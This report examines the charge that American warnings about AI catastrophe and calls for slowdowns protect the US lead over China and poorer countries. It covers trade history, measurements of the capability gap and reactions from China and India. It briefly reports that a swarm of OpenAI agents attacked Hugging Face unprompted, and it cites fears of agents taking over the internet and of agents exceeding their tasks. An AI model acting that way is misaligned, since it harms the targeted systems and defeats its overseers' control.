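# Why countries behind in AI suspect the leaders' warnings of catastrophe

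## What is the charge that a leading country is kicking away the ladder?

To kick away the ladder is to rise by some means and then keep others from using it, in order to stay ahead. The phrase comes from nineteenth-century quarrels over trade. American companies build most of the world's most capable AI models, and several of the people who run them say in public that advanced AI could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Some governments and commentators in countries that trail the United States accuse it of kicking away the ladder, saying that the warnings, and the slowdowns and restrictions that come with them, protect the American lead.

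Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, made this charge in September 2026 after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety. In Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), a collection of reactions in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Ma said that anyone who is ahead and finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and that no company would really slow down itself.

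### Tariffs, patents and machines

The image of the ladder comes from the German economist Friedrich List. When he published his main book, *The National System of Political Economy*, in 1841, British statesmen were urging continental Europe to adopt free trade. List objected that Britain had grown rich by the opposite policy. It had kept out foreign manufactures with duties and bans, restricted foreign shipping, and reserved its colonies as a market for its own goods. Whoever reaches the summit, he wrote, "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up".

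List accused British leaders of deceit as well as inconsistency. He said they knew that the old policy had worked and used Adam Smith's talk of benefits to all nations to hide this, so that foreigners would not copy it. He cited, among other evidence, a report on the German customs union by John Bowring of the British Board of Trade. As List read it, Bowring told Parliament, with many statistics, that German industry was growing fast behind its tariffs and that Britain stood to lose the German market. Bowring also told the German governments, with little evidence, that the tariffs harmed them. List concluded that Bowring believed only what he had told Parliament.

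Ha-Joon Chang, a development economist at Cambridge, revived the phrase in a 2002 book and summarised the history in *Kicking Away the Ladder*, an article at Foreign Policy In Focus. One of his main cases is the United States. American tariffs on manufactured imports averaged 35–45 per cent in 1820, 40–50 per cent in 1875, 44 per cent in 1913 and 48 per cent in 1931. The United States began to champion free trade only after the Second World War, when its industry had no serious rival, and by 1950 the average was down to 14 per cent. Britain had made the same change earlier, cutting its tariffs from 45–55 per cent in 1820 to zero by 1875. List came to favour protecting young industries during his exile in America in the 1820s, where Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, had made the case in 1791.

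Chang widened the charge beyond tariffs. Rich countries now press poor ones to respect patents and to adopt institutions such as independent central banks, yet many rich countries lacked these while they were developing. Switzerland refused to introduce a patent law until 1907, which helped its chemical firms take German ideas. The Netherlands abolished its patent law in 1869 and refused to pass a new one until 1912. Chang also describes leading countries that blocked the spread of technology directly, by controlling the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Their competitors responded by spying on their industries, poaching their workers and smuggling out their machines. This is the part of his history closest to the present dispute over AI chips.

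In a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Douglas Irwin, an economist at Dartmouth College, accepted that the tariffs had existed but disputed that they caused the growth (Irwin 2004). The young United States had high literacy, widely distributed land, stable government and a large internal market, and it might have grown in spite of its trade policy. Chang had also studied only countries that succeeded, which Irwin likened to a doctor who finds smokers among the long-lived and never checks how common smoking was among people who died young. Chang's own figures partly support Irwin's argument. German tariffs on manufactures averaged only 4–6 per cent in 1875, and Germany industrialised anyway, though Chang says the state supported industry in other ways.

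Irwin also doubted that anyone had taken the ladder away. He argued that trade rules still let developing countries protect chosen industries, and that many had stopped doing so because it had served them badly. If he is right, a rich country's advice to adopt free trade may be hypocritical but still good.

### The charge applied to AI

Explaining the AI version of this charge requires a few terms. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and the United States is currently the chief frontier state because its companies build most of them. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. Many who fear it worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad. The ones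 discussed here mainly cover chipmaking equipment and the advanced chips that companies need to train and run large models.

Amodei's appeal combined a warning of catastrophe with a call for restrictions on China. Qi reports that he asked for slower AI development, tighter limits on chip exports to China, and action against alleged distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model) by Chinese companies.

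Laid out as an argument, the charge has four steps:

1. The leading country gained its position by developing AI without restriction.
2. Having gained it, the leader warns that AI may bring catastrophe.
3. The remedy it proposes binds followers more tightly than it binds the leader.
4. Therefore others should discount the warning.

The first three steps are all open to dispute. Irwin's question applies to step 1, since American companies also had capital, researchers and chips, and the absence of rules may explain less of their lead than the accusers assume. Step 2 treats the leading country as a single speaker, but within days of Amodei's appeal Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Step 3 is plainly true of export controls, which hold back the buyer, but much less clearly true of a slowdown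 that American companies would have to observe themselves.

Even if all three hold, the conclusion does not follow, because none of them is about how AI systems behave. A landowner who has already built on a flood plain and then asks the council to ban further building there stands to gain from the ban, but the river floods just as often either way. To reach step 4, one has to add that the leader would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed. Even then, it follows only that the warning is worthless as evidence, so the probability of catastrophe has to be judged from the other evidence.

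The AI case also differs from List's in who would be harmed by a mistake. If Germany had been wrong to reject British advice, Germans would have suffered most of the harm. A loss of control over AI that began in one country could harm all the others, so a leader has a reason to want careful followers that is unrelated to staying ahead, and followers have the same reason to want a careful leader.

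A remedy can entrench a leader without anyone intending it. If every country stopped training new models on the same day, the rule would be equal, but it would preserve the leader's advantage. A ceiling at the level of today's best models would instead let followers catch up while the leader waited. Expensive safety tests before release would burden a small company more than a rich one, whatever the regulators intended. So the fact that a rule favours the leader is only weak evidence of why the leader wants it.

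### Three different objections

People who raise the charge may mean different things by it. Some think the catastrophe is very unlikely. A science minister, for example, might regard today's models as clever text predictors that will never escape anyone's control.

To distrust the motive behind a warning is to think that whoever gives it is seeking an advantage, whether or not the risk is real. This distrust also exists in leading countries. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the American software company Mozilla, argued that the heads of US AI companies would have little reason to lobby Washington against open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) unless they saw a serious competitive threat.

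An objection to the terms accepts that the risk exists but rejects how the remedy divides burdens and benefits. For example, a government might agree to limits on dangerous models only if every country that signed could keep buying chips. List records a similar objection from the trade dispute. The French minister Villèle is said to have told the British statesman George Canning that freer trade suited England's advanced industry, that French factories still needed protection, and that France would follow once they no longer needed it.

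One person can hold any mixture of these objections, and each calls for a different response. Evidence about how AI systems behave could persuade somewho doesn't believe in the risk. It would do little for someone who distrusts the motive, who would want to see the leader give something up. Villèle's kind of objection calls for a different bargain. Ma's remarks in the Global Times express only distrust of the motive; he offers no view on how likely a catastrophe is.

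### How far ahead the leader is

The charge makes sense only if the leading country has a lead worth protecting. By most measures, the United States leads China by months. Much of the evidence comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which users can access only through the developer. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough estimate of how far China is behind.

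Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only skill in cyberattacks. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined one Chinese model in five fields. The Global Times article also cites the 2026 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey.

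| Measurer | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and earlier US models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Stanford AI Index, as cited by Qi | Overall performance of top US and Chinese models | 2.7 per cent |

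Part of the spread comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. For each day in its study period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was no better. It counted a model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch AI required a higher score instead, the lag grew from four months to six.

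The choice of tests matters more. On DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models two months old. It did worse when CAISI added tests that are not public. On a private software-engineering test it scored 44 per cent against 78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while on a set of mathematics competition problems the scores were 97 and 100. According to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for the public tests.

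DeepSeek has an obvious interest in the gap looking small. CAISI has an interest too: NIST, its parent agency, describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, points out that a few of CAISI's tests have a huge effect on the overall score. CAISI says it committed to its list of tests beforehand and did not pick them for their results.

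A model can also match the leaders in one skill and be far behind them in another. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking run by Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the same month, reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average and the strongest US models got to step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model on such tasks a month earlier, had reached step 11.

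Stanford's figure looks tiny beside the others mainly because it gives the gap as a percentage rather than in months. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 index points is only about 5 per cent of the leading score, yet it corresponds to those four to six months of progress.

On this evidence, China's best released models seem to lag behind leading American ones by roughly four to eight months, and by closer to eight on tasks that developers could not prepare for. The true gap may be larger, since leading American companies do not always release their strongest models. The measurements also stop in July 2026, and one strong release on either side could change the estimate.

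A gap of that size makes China a near follower, close enough to hope to catch up. Whether it does could depend on who has to stop and when. Most countries are distant followers, which use advanced AI but build no frontier models and have little prospect of doing so soon. The line between the two groups is not sharp. The United Arab Emirates released its own model, Falcon-40B, in 2023, but it scored about 104 on Epoch AI's index when OpenAI's GPT-4 was already at about 126. A country with no model on the index has no position in the race to lose from a pause in frontier training, but restrictions on the chips it would buy and the open-weight models it would download could hurt it.

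## How has China answered American calls to slow AI down?

The clearest exchange so far began on 12 September 2026, when the head of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his personal website (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that companies must improve AI models more slowly. One of his reasons was that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen and had made AI advance much faster since about the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

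Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outsiders checking that they had. His plan had three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that everyone complied.

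In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He also backed stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

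Amodei thinks democratic countries should slow AI development only as far as they can while preserving the American lead over China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, a Global Times article (Chen, 2026). Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

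### A slowdown no longer than the lead

The limit on slowing and the request about chips are connected. If American companies may slow down only until China draws level, the most delay they can gain is the length of their lead. Slowing to half speed instead of stopping gains no more delay, because it spreads the same months over a longer period. The best Chinese models trail by roughly four to eight months, as measured by Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels, which he thought could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

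An eight-month American lead would run out during a two-year delay unless China slowed down too or the lead grew, and chip restrictions are a way to make it grow. This calculation slightly overstates Amodei's problem, because Chinese companies that learn by distilling American models would also slow down if those models improved more slowly, so the lead would last longer. Qi reports that Amodei told CBS News the next day that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

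Amodei's requests alone do not show whether he sincerely fears a loss of control and believes a Chinese lead would be dangerous, or only wants to stay ahead. The first motive would give him good reason to make all of these requests, and the second would give him good reason to make most of them. The plan would look unfair in China either way, since part of the time American companies gained for safety work would come from China falling further behind.

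### The replies

The Global Times replied first, in an editorial on Sunday 13 September. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), the newspaper said the essay appeared to be about global AI security but called it a "Cold War playbook" packed with provisions to contain China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a longer passage, in which the newspaper accused Amodei of trying to shut China out of global AI governance as well as hold back its technology. Alberto attributes the playbook phrase to Xi Jinping, China's leader, while The Korea Times attributes it to the editorial, which would commit the Chinese state to much less than a statement by Xi.

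Asked about the issue at a press conference on Monday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development. It is unclear what he meant by fearmongering, because Amodei had given one warning about AI escaping control and another about China taking the lead. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) treats Guo's words as a reply to the warning about China. The Global Times published two inconsistent accounts. Chen wrote that Guo was criticising talk of a Chinese threat, while Qi wrote that he was answering the slowdown argument in general. Chen's reading fits Guo's sentence better, since confrontation and vicious competition happen between countries. Neither account reports Guo saying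 that AI was safe.

Stan also quotes the commerce ministry as reportedly calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". This remark is less certain than Guo's, because Bloomberg's account of the reactions, in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, does not include it. If the ministry did make it, it was treating a company chief's blog post as American policy, as Stan points out. But President Donald Trump had rejected the essay's main request. The Korea Times reports that on Monday he called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States.

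Washington already restricted chip sales to China, and Amodei was asking it to keep doing so. The part of his plan that held back China was therefore already in force, but the president did not support the part that would hold back American companies. The commerce ministry's remark has some basis as a description of American policy, but this is not evidence of why Amodei wrote the essay.

China Daily, another state-owned newspaper, argued in an editorial the same day that American curbs on chips and equipment had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, and that the restrictions were now extending to software. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had both backed Amodei, and China Daily saw their support as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the three companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest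 list is announced".

The accusation of a coordinated play is weak. Altman and Musk gave their support publicly, after the essay had appeared, and Amodei had openly proposed that companies coordinate. The complaint about the club is stronger. Amodei says the steps can come in any order, so talks with Beijing need not wait, but China would still have no say in the second step, in which companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits among themselves.

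The China Daily writers said that China and the United States should still work together where neither could manage the consequences alone. They described the AI safety talks then planned between the two governments as an opportunity for practical engagement.

### What the researchers added

The Global Times also asked Chinese researchers for comment, and their objections were more specific than the ministries'. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, called Amodei's proposal inappropriate, groundless and hostile. According to Stan, Xiang complained that Amodei accepted that China's cooperation would eventually be needed, yet advocated restrictions on chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's.

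Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at the Shenzhen Institute, argued that an AI company might gain from warnings on this scale. Once people think of AI as the technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation, he said, an AI company is no longer an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". His argument does not depend on Amodei lying, since a company can benefit in this way from a warning that its chief believes.

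Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, was harsher. In Qi's article, he called the slowdown argument a packaged narrative that capital uses to protect its interests, and a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, of a research academy for international trade in Beijing, thought the fear of China was sincere but mistaken. He said Americans always assume that other countries will do to them what they would do to others.

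Xin Qiang, of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, had almost the opposite worry from Li's. He told Chen that Washington was so focused on containing China that it was in danger of neglecting safety and long-term risks. Although he thinks the Americans are taking the risk too lightly, he also made the ladder-kicking charge, saying that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages.

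A state newspaper chose whom to ask and what to print, and the same few reports spread widely, so these comments are not a survey of Chinese opinion. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), for example, is a reprint of a Global Times report. The argument was also meant for readers in China. Stan mentions a separate Global Times commentary that circulated on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, under a headline about America's "tech right" targeting Chinese AI.

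| Who replied | Main claim | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Fearmongering and confrontation disrupt global governance | Mostly the terms |
| Commerce ministry, as quoted by Stan | The United States is pursuing technological hegemony | Distrust of the motive |
| Global Times editorial | Talk of safety hides a plan to contain China | Distrust of the motive |
| China Daily editorial | US companies are protecting their dominance and writing rules without China | Both |
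| Xiang Ligang | Amodei wants China's cooperation and its containment | Both |
| Xiao Qian | Anthropic competes with Chinese models | Distrust of the motive |
| Li Yong | The slowdown argument is a cover for disappointing investments | Distrust of the motive, close to disbelief |
| Xin Qiang | Governance must not lock in existing advantages | The terms |

The Chinese responses express almost no disbelief in the risk. Li comes closest, since calling a warning a packaged narrative suggests that it is exaggerated, but even he gave no reason to think that AI systems will stay under control. People's Daily Online presents Xiang's word "groundless" as a response to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and to his call for restrictions on China, rather than as a denial of the risk.

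That silence does not prove the speakers believe in the danger, since someone who thinks an argument is insincere may not bother to say whether it is also wrong. But Chinese officials do raise similar dangers themselves. On the day Guo spoke, a state standards body published a document that listed recursive self-improvement among the things to watch.

Chinese officials also warn about AI in foreign hands. In an essay published on 13 September, the day after Amodei's, top security official Chen Yixin warned that "hostile forces" could use AI to threaten China's political system, ideology and critical information infrastructure, The Korea Times reports. He also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, and Chen made much the same argument about AI held by China's adversaries.

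### When every American position counts as containment

Some of the researchers Qi quotes go further than Xiang or Xin. They say the American debate about slowing down isn't a real one, because the executives who call for a slowdown and the officials who refuse one both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, for instance, said that officials want to uphold American hegemony and that companies talk about slowing down as a way to put pressure on China.

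There is evidence for part of this. Amodei wants to keep the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead of China, and Trump said much the same. But the three disagree about whether American companies should develop AI more slowly, and that matters a great deal to anyone worried about losing control of AI.

If a call to slow down and a refusal to slow down are both taken as signs that Americans want to contain China, nothing they say about speed could count against the accusation. The obvious way to test it is through export controls, which an American leader could loosen to give China something it wants.

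### The complaint since 2023

Chinese diplomats were making this complaint well before Amodei wrote his essay. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador Zhang Jun said that certain developed countries were seeking technological hegemony, building exclusive clubs and obstructing the technological development of others. He probably had in mind the chip export controls the United States had introduced the previous October. In the same speech he said that people must be able to stop AI systems at critical moments.

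That October, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. It states that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. It also calls for AI to remain under human control.

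In July 2025 the Chinese government followed this with a Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at a conference in Shanghai. The plan contained more about what China would offer, such as help with infrastructure, open-source technology and training for developing countries. Li Qiang, the premier, told the conference that AI risked becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

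In 2026, Chinese officials were still presenting China as a provider of AI. Chen reports that Jia Guide, an ambassador, said at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July that China was helping other countries share the benefits of AI. The Korea Times says that Xi has called for a governance framework among the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) and has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

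China's core position has hardly changed in three years. It accepts that AI is dangerous enough to need international rules, but insists that every country may develop the technology and that no small group should write the rules for everyone. It did not offer to slow its own development in any of the three statements from 2023 and 2025. The target of its complaint has widened, though. In 2023 Zhang spoke of unnamed developed countries, and by September 2026 China Daily was naming three American executives and treating their safety proposals as a new kind of trade barrier.

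Chinese officials had objected to American hegemony and exclusive clubs since 2023, which suggests that Beijing did not improvise its answer to Amodei. But they would very likely have repeated those objections however good his evidence was. That makes the answer less informative, just as we learn little from a warning that the leader would have given anyway.

### Amodei's second essay

Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September and were expected to discuss AI governance. By November the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) applauded this in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also restated the third step of his plan, which in September had been to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He now wrote that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding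 the line on export controls".

So he still wanted China to cooperate and still wanted to keep advanced chips from it, the terms that Xiang and China Daily had objected to. He also thought a full stop undesirable, partly because, he wrote, authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

Most of the second essay, however, is about rules for American companies. Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. He said Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the rest voluntarily. Such a law would apply first to American companies, so the ladder-kicking charge fits these proposals less well than it fits the export controls.

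Even some readers who share Amodei's fears distrust his strategy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a blog post from early December, thezvi objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to set an example of safety, which leads others to race as well. thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. A Chinese official could quote this criticism of Anthropic, but thezvi thinks AI is more dangerous than Amodei does.

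By the end of 2026, Amodei and the Chinese government both said they wanted international cooperation on AI safety, but they still disagreed about chip controls. The two countries could use a hotline for reporting incidents without settling that disagreement, because neither would have to give up ground in the AI race. But if China agreed to a shared limit on frontier development while the chip controls stayed in place, it would be accepting the arrangement that its newspapers had called containment.

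## What do countries much further behind object to?

India hopes to use American AI models in health care and farming, and its officials fear that Washington could cut off access. In June 2026, after restrictions involving Anthropic's models, India asked the United States to guarantee steady access. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," said S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry (ANI, *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks*, 2026). The Indian government said Washington had promised that access would continue (Seth, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, 2026).

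Countries much further behind have different complaints from China's. They have no competitive position to lose, but they depend on models and chips that other countries make. They may also have to follow rules they had no part in writing, while talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms they already suffer.

India is one of the stronger countries in this group. Its government has chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian models, including one from the company Sarvam for a model with 105 billion parameters, as Kumari reports in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*. By July 2026 the government said it had also allocated 9.3 million hours of computing time on AI chips. It would take only about a thousand chips, running day and night, to supply that in a year.

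### Why India sees no reason to pause

After Amodei's appeal in September, reporters asked India's IT ministry whether the country would slow down too. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) quotes ministry sources as saying "We are not at the frontier end of it," which was why they saw no reason to pause Indian research. They added that the government was concerned about safety and was already tightening its rules on reporting incidents, including those in which AI agents go beyond their tasks. Amodei's plan was for companies at the frontier, so this reply doesn't conflict with it. The reply also doesn't show whether the officials trusted his motives.

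Ravi Venkatesan, who founded an Indian research institute, argued in CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* that for most Indian workers "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much". He added that if Indian companies held back, foreign ones would keep selling AI to Indian customers and India would only lose the gains. This is a good reason to keep adopting today's models, but it has no bearing on whether the next generation of frontier models will stay under control.

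The ladder-kicking charge appears in the Indian press. Mint's *Why are AI pioneers suddenly calling to slow down the race?* raises the possibility that calls for a slowdown serve American interests. New rules could make it harder for start-ups to compete, which might leave India dependent on foreign platforms. But the article also suggests that India could use the moment to become an alternative supplier.

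### What governments signed in Delhi

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It was the fourth in a series that began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England with a meeting about the dangers of advanced AI. Eighty-seven countries, the European Union and one UN agency have endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026). Most of the declaration concerns access, including affordable computing, open-source applications and training for workers. The frameworks it mentions are voluntary.

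The declaration doesn't mention catastrophe or loss of control. The closest it comes is a remark that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". This omission is weak evidence that poor countries doubt the warnings more than the United States, Britain and China do, since those three endorsed the same text. Texts that need the approval of so many governments also tend to leave out whatever any of them dislikes.

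In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's organisers and head of the government's IndiaAI Mission, said that safety was still on the agenda but that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". This comes close to disbelieving in the risk, and it is a weak argument because the warnings are mainly about systems more capable than any that existed in those two years. Singh was also speaking five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

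India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was optimistic about AI but did not dismiss the danger. "While some see fear in AI, India finds its future in it," he said (Lokmat Times, report of that title, 2026). He also compared AI with nuclear power, which had shown both destructive potential and benefits, according to the official summary (PMIndia, *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He said that people must "keep the command in our own hands" (PMIndia, *PM’s address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

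India is polite to American companies, but it may not trust them. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* describes a government that wants to lead the Global South and keep its independence while it relies on large technology companies for critical infrastructure. That reliance gives India a reason not to accuse them of bad faith.

### Rules from elsewhere, harms at home

Most countries have had little part in writing international rules for AI. In 2024 the UN looked at the seven most important initiatives and found that only the G7 countries had joined all of them, while a hundred states had joined none, as Chesterman (2026) recounts in *Architecture Without an Architect?*. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that, as a result, countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have to conform to frameworks that often overlook their circumstances.

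There is still a practical case for small meetings. Lucia Velasco, of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, asked in Transformer what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country nowhere near building such systems. She and her co-authors proposed that a core group of leading countries and companies handle the safety of advanced AI, while a wider group works on its public benefits. That might produce agreements faster, but it would also exclude countries much further behind from decisions about a danger that could reach them.

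The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 has different priorities from Bletchley's. Okolo and Raji list its four classes of risk:

- Environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' demand for water.
- System-level risks, such as bias and failures of data protection.
- Structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI.
- Risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of native knowledge.

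Loss of control does not appear in their summary. But a regulator with few staff can reasonably deal with data theft first without thinking that anyone has lied about rogue AI.

*The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, an article published on the OECD's AI website before the Delhi summit, makes the stronger complaint that talk of extinction dominates many international forums and often overshadows more immediate problems. The complaint fits Bletchley, where safety was the only subject, but it fits Delhi poorly because safety was one of many subjects there.

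### Do limits on computing power enforce underdevelopment?

Some scholars think that rules made in the name of safety keep poor countries from developing. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) begins with the American practice of judging a model's danger by the computing power used to train it. An executive order by President Joe Biden singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2025 his administration added a tiered system for exporting chips, which favoured trusted allies, shut out adversaries and set quotas for other countries. Within four months the Trump administration announced it would scrap the system.

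Gupta and Reddie consider computing power a poor measure of danger. Ukraine's military, for example, uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest chips. If small models can be weapons, restricting the biggest chips offers limited protection and still harms the countries that cannot buy them. They write that for the Global South, this kind of safety amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment". Local developers cannot get the chips and must rent software or computing from rich countries, while their governments import surveillance tools that no computing threshold covers.

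The argument works better against quotas than against thresholds. Suppose India had used all 9.3 million of its chip-hours on one model. If each chip could do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, like Nvidia's H100, and ran at 40 per cent of that speed, the total would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of Biden's threshold. A rule that applied only above the threshold would therefore not cover such a project and would bind mainly the largest developers. But a quota limits what a country can buy even if nobody there has done anything dangerous, and it can stop local companies from ever growing large.

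Even quotas would explain only part of the gap. Okolo and Raji put internet penetration at 37 per cent in Africa and 67 per cent worldwide. They also cite an estimate that training a leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027, and describe how higher salaries draw researchers abroad. Lifting every export control would leave these problems in place. Gupta and Reddie's phrase is a fair warning about what lasting quotas could do, but they don't estimate how much development the existing rules have prevented.

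### Reasons of their own to worry

Poorer countries can also have reason to worry about advanced AI. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) gives six reasons why they face particular threats from systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. Loss of control is only one of the six, and it comes last.

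The first objection is about trade. Many poorer countries have relied on cheap labour, in factories and more recently in telemarketing and IT services. If AI does this work for less, companies in rich countries may bring it home. Abungu and his co-authors also expect AI to make armed conflicts deadlier, help repressive governments stay in power, expose people to manipulation on a new scale and further marginalise local cultures. Finally, they accept that because nobody has a foolproof way to make the most advanced models act on good values, AI could cause great loss of life, possibly even human extinction.

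The trade argument is awkward for governments that ask mainly for access. An Indian telemarketer who loses her job to an AI model gains little from her country's right to use that model. If AI does its damage by lowering wages, a poor country could have more reason than a rich one to want frontier AI development to slow down. Cheap medical advice and teaching from AI might outweigh the lost wages, but nobody knows yet. The paper relies on expert predictions and on weaknesses these countries already have, so it gives them good reason to pay attention but does not show how big the risks are.

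These countries may also have more influence than outsiders assume. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) point out that countries such as India could host the data centres that train dangerous models, and that developers there could modify open-weight models. They ask what would happen if the Global South came to see highly capable AI as crucial to its own development. The Delhi declaration comes close to that view, crediting wide adoption of AI with "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development".

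### What China offers, and what it gains

China has built its offer around these complaints. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Brazil, Russia, Cuba and ten African states among the founders. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country signed. The agreement had 38 signatories by late November, according to the Russian site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

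WAICO gives countries outside the Western groupings a forum of their own. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. "It cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies," he said of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But WAICO is outside the UN system, and China proposed it, hosts it and was the first to ratify the agreement.

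Xi also announced 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for developing countries, the Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Abungu and Iradukunda count more than 130 countries in the Global South, so an even split would give each country fewer than 40 places.

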